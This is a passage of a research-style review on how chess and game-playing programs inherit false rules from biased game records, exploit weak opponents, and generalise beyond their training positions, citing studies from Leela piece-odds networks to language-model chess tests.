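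The network with the recent path predicted the demonstrations better, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions.

Analysing the record more carefully does not always reveal the false cue. De Haan and colleagues tried this on the control task MountainCar, in which a car has to gain momentum to climb out of a valley. They measured how much information each of the policy's three inputs gave about the expert's action. The two real causes scored 0.377 and 0.707 bits, and the misleading input scored 0.654, so it predicted the action better than one of the real causes. A standard statistical correction for the previous situation and action reduced all three scores to nearly zero, so it could not separate them either.

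Their remedy was to train one network to work with any subset of its inputs, let it act using different subsets, and use the rewards to work out which inputs to keep. On MountainCar and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, this removed most of the damage after a few dozen trial runs. It also worked on the Atari games. Asking the expert for advice instead helped in the two control tasks but not in the Atari games.

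These experiments show the effect clearly but are weaker evidence of how common it is, because de Haan and colleagues added the misleading cue themselves. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) raises this limitation and studies a more natural case, in which a policy can infer its previous action from past observations and learns to repeat it. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues offer another remedy, which identifies misleading inputs by changing a task's starting state. They tested it only on two simple control tasks, but the idea suits chess because a program can start a game from any position.

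### Learning from the games that ended in a win

Another way to use a record is to train a network to predict the next move from the position and the final result of the game. The programmer then sets the result to "win", and the program plays the move the network predicts. Researchers call this a return-conditioned policy, and the best-known design is the Decision Transformer.

In the invented record, this makes the queen sacrifice more frequent. By Bayes' rule,

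$$P(Q \mid \text{win}) = \frac{P(Q)\,P(\text{win} \mid Q)}{P(\text{win})} = \frac{0.0045 \times 0.847}{0.40} \approx 0.0095.$$

Grandmasters gave up the queen in 0.45% of all the positions, but in 0.95% of the positions from games they won. A network that copies only the won games would therefore give up its queen about twice as often as one that copies all the games, if it cannot distinguish the two kinds of sacrifice and chooses each move with the probability it predicts for that move.

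Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, examined the same fault in games of chance. In their smallest test, the program chooses among three actions. One always pays 1, and the other two are gambles that lose money on average. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but has an average result of −2.5. The training data come from a player who chooses at random, so among the rounds that paid exactly 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third used this gamble. A program that copies those rounds gambles a third of the time, and its average result is

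$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) \approx -0.17.$$

Studying more rounds selected in the same way cannot help the program, because the selection leaves out those in which the gamble lost.

The second test was Connect Four, in which two players drop tiles into columns and the first to line up four wins. The opponent played perfectly except that it had a 20% chance of failing to block in the rightmost column. Half the training data came from a nearly perfect player. The other half came from a player that put every tile in the rightmost column, which wins only if the opponent fails to block. Both kinds of play appear among the won games, but only one wins reliably. The third test was a shortened version of the puzzle 2048, where the program must build a tile worth 128 and new tiles appear at random.

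Paster and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with two alternatives. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) estimates the value of each action and keeps its estimates low for actions that are rare in the data. Their method, ESPER, groups games by how the player behaved, so that the groups carry no information about luck. It then replaces each game's result with the average result of its group and trains the policy on those averages. The scores below are averages over three training runs, and the maximum is 1.

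| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Decision Transformer's score in Connect Four is uncertain. The paper's main results table gives 0.8, but according to its text, this kind of policy could not average more than 0.2, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. All three figures are well below ESPER's 0.99. In 2048, increasing the training data from 5% to 100% of 5 million steps did not improve the policy conditioned on the final result.

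Paster and colleagues also proved that such a policy can be relied on to reach its target only if selecting the games that reached the target does not change how the rest of the world appears to behave. Chess has no dice, but a human opponent's replies vary, and selecting won games selects the replies too. In the invented record, an unsound queen sacrifice wins 2% of the time, when the opponent misses the right answer. Every opponent who faces the sacrifice in the won games makes that mistake, so a program trained only on those games plays as if the next opponent will make it too.

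### When search helps and when it does harm

Even a short search will reject a pointless queen sacrifice if the evaluation has learned the value of a queen. Otherwise, the search usually has to reach a checkmate to override the false rule.

However, an opponent with an extra queen may need thirty moves to give checkmate, and most searches stop long before that. The program then relies on its evaluation of positions in which it has no queen and some sort of attack. If it learned from the record with early resignations, about 94% of such positions in its training data came from games that the side without the queen won. If the network overrates the position after every reply by the opponent, even minimax search will choose the sacrifice.

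In that case the search makes the mistake worse. It compares many possible futures and picks the one with the highest estimate, so it tends to find positions that the network overrates. This happens even with random errors. Suppose 30 moves are equally good and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.2 too high on average. A false rule has a stronger effect, because it raises the estimate of every position of a certain kind, and the search can look for a way to reach one.

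A program can reach a position it overrates more easily when the opponent can't prevent it. If the position requires the opponent's help, a search that assumes good replies will usually show that the program can't reach it. But a player can nearly always offer the queen, or move it to the middle of the board, without help. Searching further ahead also gives the program more ways to prepare such a move. With 35 legal moves at each turn, it can try 35 single moves and about 1,200 sequences of two, before counting the opponent's replies.

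This argument is based on how search works, not on an experiment with queen sacrifices. NeuroChess offers limited support. In the game Thrun printed, it looked three half-moves ahead and still brought its queen out too early.

Monte Carlo tree search is partly protected if its policy comes from the same record. A policy that copies all the invented games gives the sacrifice a probability of 0.45%, so the search seldom tries it, even if the value function rates it highly.

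A program that plays out its bad sacrifices can produce the lost games missing from the record. Those games can correct the rule only if the opponent takes the queen and then wins.

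## What does a program learn from opponents who do not punish its mistakes?

A program that trains by playing games avoids the bias in a record of grandmaster games, but what it learns applies only to the opponent it plays. If that opponent seldom finds the right answer to an unsound sacrifice, the program learns to make the sacrifice, because it is the better move as long as the opponent stays the same.

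### When an unsound sacrifice pays

Take an invented position in which the program can give up its queen or make a quiet move that wins 55% of the time against anyone. The sacrifice wins 98% of the time if the opponent errs and 2% if the opponent answers correctly. If $e$ is the opponent's chance of error, the sacrifice wins with probability

$$0.98\,e + 0.02\,(1-e) = 0.02 + 0.96\,e.$$

This is more than 0.55 when $e$ is greater than $0.53/0.96$, or about 55%. The sacrifice is unsound whatever the value of $e$, because best play by the opponent cuts the program's winning chances from 55% to 2%.

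| Opponent's chance of error | Sacrifice wins | Quiet move wins |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 69.2% | 55% |
| 10% | 11.6% | 55% |
| 0% | 2% | 55% |

A program that trains against the opponent who errs 70% of the time learns to sacrifice every time, which gains it 14 percentage points. Against an opponent who errs 10% of the time, the same policy loses it 43 points. The training games accurately showed that sacrificing helps against the first opponent, but this stopped being true when the opponent changed, a case of distribution shift.

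The program may also be slow to adapt. Suppose it made the sacrifice 10,000 times in training and keeps a plain average of all the results. It needs about 3,300 more sacrifices against the better opponent before the average drops below 55%, and it fails to win about 2,900 of those games. A program that gives recent games more weight would adapt sooner, and one that has stopped learning would never adapt.

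The threshold also depends on how good the alternative is. If the program is in trouble and the quiet move wins only 5% of the time, the sacrifice is the better choice once the opponent's chance of error exceeds about 3%. A player who is far behind therefore has good reason to try moves that a strong opponent would refute.

### Why a best response is brittle

A best response is a strategy that scores as high as possible against one fixed opponent, however badly it does against others. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) gives an example from a tiny version of Battleships. Each player hides a one-square ship on a board of four squares, and they take turns to shoot. The opponent shoots second and always leaves the top-left corner until last, so a player who hides their ship there wins every game.

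An opponent who expected the ship to be in the corner would shoot there first. The player would then win only by hitting with the opening shot, which happens a quarter of the time. The table shows how the player's average result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, changes with how often the player hides the ship in the corner, if the remaining games are spread evenly over the other squares.

| Games with the ship in the corner | Opponent who leaves the corner until last | Opponent who knows the player's habits |
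|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 |
| 100% | 1 | −0.5 |

In this game, everything the player gains against the careless opponent is lost in equal measure against the informed one.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling studied the same problem in poker in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007). Their best responses won heavily against the program they were designed to beat but generally lost to other programs. As a compromise, they proposed the restricted Nash response, which assumes that the opponent follows the known strategy with probability $p$ and otherwise plays as well as possible, knowing that the player has prepared for the known strategy. Setting $p$ to 1 gives the ordinary best response, and 0 gives fully cautious play. According to Milec and colleagues, varying $p$ produces the best available trade-offs between winnings against the known opponent and exploitability.

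In the chess example, suppose the known opponent errs 70% of the time and the alternative opponent never errs. If $p$ is the probability that the program faces the known opponent, the sacrifice wins with probability $0.02 + 0.672\,p$ and is the better choice only if $p$ is at least 79%. Chess has no hidden information, so there is little room for a compromise within one position, and the program switches abruptly from the quiet move to the sacrifice at that threshold. Milec and colleagues describe a similar switch in noughts and crosses, where a player can take a safe draw or try a move that wins against a faulty opponent and loses to anyone else. The risky move is better if $p$ is above 0.5.

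A program with a good model of its opponent can still miss the opponent's mistakes if its search assumes correct play beyond a certain depth. In the Battleships example, an earlier method found the winning corner only when it looked at least three of the opponent's moves ahead. Milec and colleagues instead estimate the values at the edge of the search by playing sample games against the model of the opponent. In Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards, their method won 2.3 per hand and the earlier method won 1 against an opponent who folded too readily in the first round and bet on everything in the second. Against 1,000 random opponents the difference was small, 2.54 compared with 2.48. Beyond the search depth, the program considered only two styles of play for itself, and with so few it couldn't produce an unexploitable strategy even at the most cautious settings.

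### Training with one partner or with many

A program can also become too specialised to an opponent that learns alongside it. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) measured this in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two players together from scratch several times, changing only the random starting numbers, and then paired the first player from one run with the second player from another. The players had learned the same game by the same method, so any drop in their scores came from meeting an unfamiliar partner.

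They called this effect joint-policy correlation and measured it as

$$R = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D},$$

where $\bar D$ is the average score of players who trained together and $\bar O$ is the average score of players from different runs. If original pairs score 20 on average and mixed pairs score 8, $R$ is 0.6, which means that the players lose 60% of their score when they change partners. In small laser-tag games, the loss ranged from about a third to over 70%. In a game about gathering food it was close to zero, so the effect depends heavily on how much the players need to react to each other.

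Their remedy was to train against a population of policies.

1. Start with a small set of policies for each player and measure how they score against one another.
2. Use the scores to calculate a mixture of the opponent's policies, with a probability for each one.
3. Train a new policy to do well against opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the set and repeat.

This greatly reduced the loss in laser tag. League training, a later method, also uses a population of opponents.

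The chess example shows why such a mixture helps. If half the training opponents err 70% of the time and half err 10% of the time, the average chance of error is 40%, which is below the threshold. The sacrifice then wins only about 40% of the games, and the program learns to prefer the quiet move. This works only if some of the opponents know the right answer, because adding more opponents who all miss it would not change what the program learns.

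### Chess networks that start without a queen

The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's design, have trained networks to beat opponents who make mistakes. Their programs play people on the chess site Lichess with one or more of their own pieces missing from the start, a handicap known as piece odds. A program that starts without its queen would lose to best play, so it can win only if its opponent makes a mistake.

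At first the volunteers used ordinary networks with a setting called contempt, which makes the engine play as if its opponent were weaker. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), play got worse quickly as more pieces were removed. The networks did especially badly without bishops. They seemed to evaluate positions as if the bishops were still there, and did not account for the resulting pawn weaknesses. They had learned from normal games, which never begin with a bishop missing.

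The volunteers then trained networks on odds games. In *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, Marcogio9 (2024) writes that the first set of games came from the original engine playing without one of its knights against an engine that imitated strong human play. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman says that the group used between 100,000 and 500,000 games for each network. They started from a strong existing network, because training one from scratch would have taken millions of games. The opponents were mostly networks trained on human games, such as Maia.

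Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of the games, explains in Kaufman's discussion thread that the two sides never swapped colours. The network therefore learned how a strong player plays one side and how a human plays the other. This helps the search look for moves whose refutation a person is likely to miss.

The stronger side always had the white pieces in these games. To play Black, the program uses a modified version of the engine that swaps the colours before the network evaluates a position. In spring 2025, at three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, a Lichess player needed a rating of about 2767 to break even against the program when it played White without its queen, but only 2607 when it played Black without its queen (Kaufman, 2025, *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*). On this scale, a player rated 160 points higher scores about 72%. Kaufman considers the one-sided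 training a major issue. However, Black also moves second, and the project estimates that the colours normally differ by about 100 points in odds chess, so the training may explain only part of the gap.

### Results against titled players

In 2024 the knight-odds network played 18 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds per move. It won 14, drew 2 and lost 2. Marcogio9 compares this with the best earlier result, the engine Komodo Dragon's 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses over three matches against grandmasters. The Lenderman match was unofficial and involved only one opponent, but the margin is large.

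In 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could outscore the program over 30 games of fast chess. The program played White without its queen, and the human played without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the program scored over 86% in about the first 300 games. Kaufman therefore allowed a slower time limit of three minutes plus one second per move, and more than 400 games followed at that speed. Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong outscored the program, by 20 points to 14, after losing the first day. The next best player, the international master Felix Xie, scored 25 points to the program's 32.

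The program had no network trained for this handicap, so it used one trained to play without a rook. Its success suggests that learning to play with one handicap helps a network play with another, at least when the two are similar.

Fast chess favours the program because people make more mistakes when they are short of time. Players needed more than 70 moves on average to beat it, and they often failed to win endgames in which they were still about a piece ahead. Kaufman expects its results to get noticeably worse with every extra minute. In the challenge, the program performed over 100 rating points better at the faster speeds, which gives some support for this. But most players tried the slower games after practising at the faster speed, so experience may account for some of the difference.

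The project's posts include results against people and human-like networks but no match against a strong engine. Giving such an engine an extra queen would reveal little about the program's style, because the handicap alone would decide the match. A match in which both sides start with all their pieces would be a more useful test.

Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows Leela retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, although this worsens its position. According to the post, an opponent of Leela's strength would probably punish the move, but people often go wrong later. This is one writer's opinion of a few positions. By simple arithmetic, though, even a small chance that the opponent will err can justify a bad move when a program is nearly lost. If the program played the same way from an equal position, it would throw away good chances.

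### Search that keeps the opponent weak

Training against weak opponents isn't enough if the program then searches as if its opponent were strong. The longer Monte Carlo tree search runs, the better the imagined opponent plays, until it can refute every trap.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changes the search to prevent this. When the opponent is to move, the search works normally until the position has been visited a fixed number of times. It then records the share of visits each reply has received and picks replies at random in those proportions from then on. It still searches the program's own moves normally.

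Suppose the search stops updating the opponent's choices after 40 visits, 24 to mistakes and 16 to the correct answer. The sacrifice in the invented position then keeps a value of about 0.60 however long the search continues. An ordinary search would send nearly all later visits to the correct answer, so the value would fall towards 0.02.

Joshi compared the two kinds of search in games where the program started without its queen against one fixed opponent.

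| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with the modified search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Ordinary search got worse as the number of positions rose from 800 to 20,000, while the modified search kept improving. The test used only one opponent, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, but Joshi also reports that the Lichess programs gained about 150 rating points against people after the change.

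The drawback is that the program sometimes blunders. A regular opponent in Kaufman's thread noticed that the queen-odds program occasionally made a one-move mistake, sometimes right after the opening, and quickly lost. The player suspected overloaded hardware, but Kaufman thinks the likelier cause is that the search limited the imagined opponent to 40 positions, his estimate of a fair opponent at those odds. If the search of those 40 positions misses a strong reply, the program plays as if the reply did not exist. According to Mcgowan, a later version assumes a normal opponent in part of its search to catch most of these blunders.

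Joshi's games of ordinary chess also show the harm. Two copies of the engine played each other with all their pieces, 100 games at each setting. With ordinary search, most games were drawn. When the limit on the opponent was 5 to 8 visits, wins and losses were about as common as draws, and with a limit of one visit they were more than two and a half times as common as draws. Joshi explains that each side starts to choose moves that work only against a weak opponent, which makes the play worse. He thinks such games could be useful for training, because they contain far more unusual positions and tend to reach positions that the network misjudges.

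### Whether to exploit a weak opponent

The alternative is to play well against anyone and take whatever the opponent's mistakes happen to give. Obscuro does this in Fog of War chess, where players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. Zhang and Sandholm, who describe the program in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2026), designed it to approximate a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Obscuro does not try to model its opponent.

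In one of Obscuro's endgames, this style led to a sacrifice that would be wrong against a weak player. Obscuro was slightly behind and gave up a rook to draw out the enemy king. It could then attack the king with its bishop from either of two squares. If it chose at random, the opponent had to guess where the attack came from, and Obscuro would win at once half the time. If the attack failed, it would be three points of material behind. Zhang and Sandholm argue that the sacrifice is probably best against a perfect opponent. A much weaker opponent would probably lose the endgame anyway, so Obscuro would win more than half the time without the sacrifice.

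Zhang and Sandholm accept that Obscuro may do worse against weak players than a program built to exploit them. But Obscuro won 97 of 100 games against players of mixed strength, so an exploiting program could have won at most three more. Obscuro also beat a random opponent 1,000 times in a row and won 16 of 20 games against the top-ranked player.

A poker program has more to gain from exploiting a bad player's mistakes, because the amount won matters and a cautious strategy can win far less than those mistakes allow. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker program to learn an opponent's habits during play. The program records every bet and revealed card from earlier hands, and a neural network summarizes this record to help choose the next bet. It trained against strong versions of itself, older versions, and eight simple weak players, such as one that nearly always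 raises and one that nearly always folds.

The table gives average winnings per hand in Leduc Hold'em, measured in big blinds, the standard unit of betting. The last row shows the most that anyone could win from each opponent, averaged across the opponents.

| Strategy | Weak players met in training | New weak players |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| AlphaExploitem without its record of earlier hands | 0.54 | 0.52 |
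| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Perfect best response | 1.53 | 1.92 |

AlphaExploitem won more than twice as much as the equilibrium strategy. About half its winnings depended on the record of earlier hands, and it did equally well against players not included in its training. Its advantage was largest against reckless players, but it could win little from very cautious ones.

To check whether AlphaExploitem's approach left it vulnerable, Murgoci and colleagues played it against an equilibrium strategy, and it came close to breaking even. This is limited evidence of safety against other opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy chooses each option a third of the time, and a player who always chooses rock breaks even against it but loses every game to someone who always chooses paper. To find out how much AlphaExploitem could lose, somebody would have to train an opponent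 specifically to beat it, perhaps one that plays badly for a while and then changes its style. Nearly all the weak players in the tests followed fixed rules, and both test games were far smaller than the poker that people play.

In the chess example, a program that could recognise its opponent would sacrifice its queen against the player who errs 70% of the time and make the quiet move against the player who errs 10% of the time. If it met them equally often, it would win about 62% of its games, compared with 55% if it always made the quiet move and 40% if it always sacrificed. But the sacrifice is the better choice only when the probability of facing the weaker player is above about 75%, and a single game may not provide enough evidence to establish that.

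## Do networks trained on human games still inherit the flaw?

A network that plays without search has the least protection against a false rule, because nothing checks its output. Some of these networks use human games only as a source of positions and learn the value of each move from an engine, so the misleading win rate never enters their training. Others copy the moves or the text of human games, including the players' mistakes. None of the studies below counted how often either kind gives up its queen unsoundly, so the frequency is unknown.

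### Scoring the moves that people rejected

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built the best-known example in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They downloaded 10 million games from Lichess and extracted about 530 million unique positions. Stockfish 16 then evaluated every legal move in each position for 50 milliseconds. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, contains values for 15.3 billion moves, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 24 years to produce.

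Each value is a win percentage, calculated from Stockfish's evaluation:

$$\text{win\%} = \frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368\,c}},$$

where $c$ is the player's advantage in hundredths of a pawn. A level position gets 50%, a position nine pawns behind gets 3.5%, and a forced checkmate gets 100%.

In the two positions near the start, the queen sacrifice on e8 gets 100% when Black's queen is on a2, because it forces checkmate, but about 3.5% when Black's queen is on a4, because White ends up a queen behind. A record of strong play would contain only the first case, but an engine that scores every legal move also supplies the second.

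In the invented record of grandmaster games, the queen sacrifices won 85% of the time. If an engine scored the sacrifice in all 100,000 positions, the average value would be only about 2.5%. A network that couldn't tell sound sacrifices from unsound ones would keep its queen even when the sacrifice was sound.

### Copying the best move or learning what each move is worth

Ruoss and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to play chess. One network learned the value of each move, another learned the value of each position, and a third used behavioural cloning, learning to copy Stockfish's best move rather than the move the human had played. The table compares small versions trained on a million games, with ratings relative to the cloning network's.

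| What the network learned | Puzzles solved | Chose Stockfish's best move | Rating lead, same games | Rating lead, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | 63.0% | 492 | 252 |
| Value of each position | 77.5% | 58.5% | 257 | 264 |
| Best move only | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

A game supplies about 29 times as many move values as best moves, which gives the first network an advantage. In the last column, all three networks learned from 40 million examples, and the first still led the cloning network by 252 points, enough to score about 81% against it. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that cloning throws away too much information. The network learns that Stockfish chose a quiet move but not whether the queen sacrifice was slightly worse or lost at once. They suspect that copying Stockfish's full ranking of the moves would close most of the gap, but they didn't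 test this.

The network trained on positions did just as well with equal data, although its data included the result of a bad move only if somebody had played it. Amateurs on Lichess probably lose their queens for nothing often enough to supply examples, and Stockfish scores the position correctly even if the opponent later fails to win. Accurate values may therefore matter more than a value for every rejected move. The difference between the networks might be larger if they were trained on grandmaster games, where such positions are rare.

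How often each position appeared in the training data also mattered. When Ruoss and colleagues trained a network on positions in their natural proportions, with common openings repeated as often as people play them, it solved 49.9% of the puzzles instead of 83.3%.

### How well the networks play, and where they fail

The largest network had 270 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It reached a Lichess rating of 2895 in 174 fast games against people, but only 2299 against other programs.

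| Program | Rating against programs | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | 2054 | 88.9% |
| Network with 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy without search | 2224 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | 2620 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used to score the moves | 2713 | 99.8% |

Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap of almost 600 points. People resign lost games, while programs play on; the ratings of people and programs may not be comparable; and programs may punish tactical mistakes more severely. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) adds that nearly all the evidence on how these networks perform against people comes from fast online games. The only other record it found for networks of this type is a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100.

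Chess masters who reviewed the largest network's games found that it often gave up material for long-term gains and tended to set its opponents difficult problems, even with moves that weren't the best. Some of the sacrifices were sound, but one, a knight for a pawn on move 11 to expose the enemy king, was unjustified according to Stockfish. The opponent missed the precise moves needed for an advantage, blundered six moves later and lost.

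In another game the network gave up a rook for a knight and rated its own side as better. Stockfish rated the other side as better, and the masters' analysis supported Stockfish. By the network's next turn, its evaluation agreed with Stockfish's. A search of only two half-moves would probably have corrected the mistake before the network moved.

The masters also describe a plain blunder against another program. The network's bishop took a pawn on h3, and White moved a pawn from g3 to g4, which blocked the bishop's retreat and opened a line for White's queen to take it. A search of four half-moves would have found the loss.

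These errors can't come from the bias in grandmaster results, because the network wasn't trained on game results. A likelier cause is that it picks the move with the highest of about 30 imperfect estimates, and the highest estimate tends to be too high. The review covers only selected examples, so it doesn't show how often the network makes these errors.

Ruoss and colleagues also report two technical failures. The network receives only the current position, so it can't detect that a position is about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. It can also fail to finish a won game. They divided the win percentages into 128 equal steps, and the top step starts at 99.2%, or a lead of about 13 pawns. Any forced checkmate falls in this step, however many moves it takes. If a player is far enough ahead, a move that gives away a rook can have the same target value as one that keeps it.

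In such positions the network sometimes switched between winning plans and risked a draw or even a loss, so material lost there is weak evidence that it had learned a false rule. Ruoss and colleagues worked around the problem by letting Stockfish choose among the network's five best moves when the network scored all five above 99% and Stockfish agreed.

Networks can also sacrifice material too rarely. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) traces how the move probabilities in a chess network change from one layer to the next. In one puzzle, a winning rook sacrifice had a probability of up to 88% in the middle layers but only 12% in the final output. Two quieter rook moves overtook it with 40% and 23%, although Stockfish evaluates both as roughly level. The network's value function gave the position after the sacrifice a 97.9% chance of winning, so the policy made the mistake despite a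 correct evaluation.

According to *Beyond Search-Imitation*, a network that copies an engine with search also trains on different positions from those it reaches in its own games, because it is weaker and does not search. This is the same distribution shift that affected the kart-racing program. The paper's remedy is to keep training the network on games it plays against itself without search.

### Networks that imitate the players

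Maia, which supplied human-like opponents for the piece-odds networks, copies people directly. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes nine versions, each trained on 12 million games from one rating range between 1100 and 1900. Even the version for players rated 1900 correctly predicted 46% of the moves of players rated 1100. No version of Stockfish or Leela exceeded that percentage at any human level tested.

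A policy that copies people accurately should also copy how often they make unsound sacrifices. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) found that Maia recommends captures and checks more often than Leela does. Many failed sacrifices begin with a capture or check, but the study counted types of move and did not determine which ones lost material for nothing.

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained networks only on the text of 16 million Lichess games, without giving them the rules or a picture of the board. The networks learned to predict the next character in the list of moves, and 99.8% of the larger network's moves were legal. Knowing a player's skill helps predict their next move, so Karvonen checked whether the networks estimated it.

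1. He recorded the 512 numbers that a layer produced while the network read moves 25 to 35 of a game.
2. He trained a weighted sum of those numbers, called a linear probe, to tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050.
3. He repeated the test on an untrained network with random numbers inside, to see how much the probe could work out by itself.

The probe was right 90.5% of the time with the larger trained network and 69.3% with the untrained one. The trained network had therefore learned something about playing strength without being given the ratings.

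Karvonen then changed the estimate. He averaged the internal numbers over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak players, and subtracted the second average from the first. This gave a direction $v$ that pointed towards stronger play. During a game he replaced the network's internal state $x$ with

$$x' = x + \alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size and direction of the change. The table shows the scores against the weakest setting of Stockfish over 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

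| Network and opening | Unchanged | Towards strong play | Towards weak play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, normal opening | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller, normal opening | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Larger, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

After a normal opening, the change towards strong play made little difference. After 20 random moves, it raised the larger network's score from 16.7% to 43.2%, which reversed half of the drop caused by the random opening. Karvonen suggests that a random opening looks like a game between weak players, so the network predicts weak moves. In support of this, his probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 random openings as weak play.

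The probe result is less convincing than the change in the scores, because Karvonen trained the probe on ordinary games and it may be less accurate on random ones. He also reports results for the best settings he found, so the gains may be slightly smaller in a new test. Still, the networks could clearly play better than they did. If his explanation is right, a network that loses its queen for nothing might play even worse afterwards because the game now looks like one played by beginners, though nobody has tested this with sacrifices.

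*Playing Dumb* (2026) finds a similar pattern in Maia-2, a later network whose moves depend on a chosen skill level. When the skill level is lowered, the network blunders more, but its internal numbers still contain information about the threat it fails to answer. Changing those numbers can bring back the stronger move. A blunder by such a network may therefore be a correct prediction of what a weak player would do. The program in the anecdote supposedly had a different fault, which was that it had learned something false about what wins games.

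### Positions unlike the training games

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested how far a cloned policy can generalize beyond its examples. They removed from ChessBench every position that could only arise after a pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens, and trained a 270-million-parameter network on Stockfish's best moves in the remaining positions. They then tested the network on positions of the kind they had removed and on others that no normal game could produce.

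| Positions | Legal moves | Chose Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network followed the rules much more reliably than it found good moves. The low figure for shuffled starts makes the problem look worse than it is, because many opening moves are about equally good and the network's choice was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time. The puzzles are easier to interpret because each usually has only one good move. The unfamiliar pieces made little difference to the network's results on them.

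The results from whole games were mixed. In a tournament with five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network finished third at normal chess but fifth at Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. On Lichess, its ratings for the two games were almost equal, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and no longer have them in Chess960, while Stockfish searches as usual.

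Ruoss and colleagues found that their smallest network's rating against other programs fell from 2054 to 1539 when it played Chess960. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) attributes a similar fall to the 270-million-parameter network, but Ruoss and colleagues report the test only for the smallest one.

*Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026) reports a much larger difference. Tang trained the same small language model on two sets of positions, both labelled with the best move, and tested each version on checkmate puzzles. The version trained on puzzles found the right move in 81.7% of positions and made legal moves in 98.5%. The version trained on Stockfish's games found the right move in 2.2% and made legal moves in 28.3%.

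Tang concludes that the type of position in the training data largely determines whether the model makes legal moves. But the puzzle set had 13.3 million positions and the game set only about 55,000, so the model trained on games also had far less to learn from. Without sets of equal size, we can't tell how much of the gap between the models comes from the type of position.

### General language models

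Language models such as GPT and Claude are trained on text that includes chess games and books. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested three generations of GPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, as well as Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6. They used 500 positions of each of three kinds: common opening positions, positions after ten random moves by each side, and boards with pieces placed at random.

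The models played worse as the positions became less familiar. On the random boards, models with little or no reasoning before the answer did no better than a player choosing random legal moves, and every model made many more illegal moves. An illegal move counted as a loss of ten pawns, and the random player never made one, so a model could choose better legal moves than the random player and still get the same average. Reasoning improved the results, but each additional word of it helped less on unfamiliar boards.

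In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models give equivalent positions the same evaluation, as other researchers have done with engines that search. They gave six models 500 pairs of positions for each type of change. One change swapped the colours, so the evaluation should keep its size and change sign. Another reflected the board from left to right, and a third described the same position in words instead of chess notation. They also compared positions one random move apart, where the model's evaluation should change by as much as Stockfish's. The table gives the average errors in pawns.

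| Model | Colours swapped | Left-right reflection | One move apart | Described in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.17 | 1.81 | 2.98 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.99 | 1.96 | 3.18 | 0.62 |
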